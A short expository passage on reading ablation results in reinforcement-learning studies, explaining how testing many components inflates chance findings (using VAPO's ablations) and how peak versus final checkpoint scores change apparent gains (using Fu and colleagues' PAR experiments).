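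Testing many components makes chance findings more likely. Suppose none of seven components has any effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each version runs once, the largest of the seven apparent drops will average about 2.7 points. VAPO's three smallest drops, of 5 to 7 points, are larger than that, but they would be less convincing if the standard deviation between ablated runs were 4 points.

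Ablations can also disagree because they report scores from different checkpoints. A peak score excludes any later collapse, while a score from the end of training includes it. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, PAR's advantage over the unchanged reward would have looked smaller if they had reported peak scores instead of final ones.
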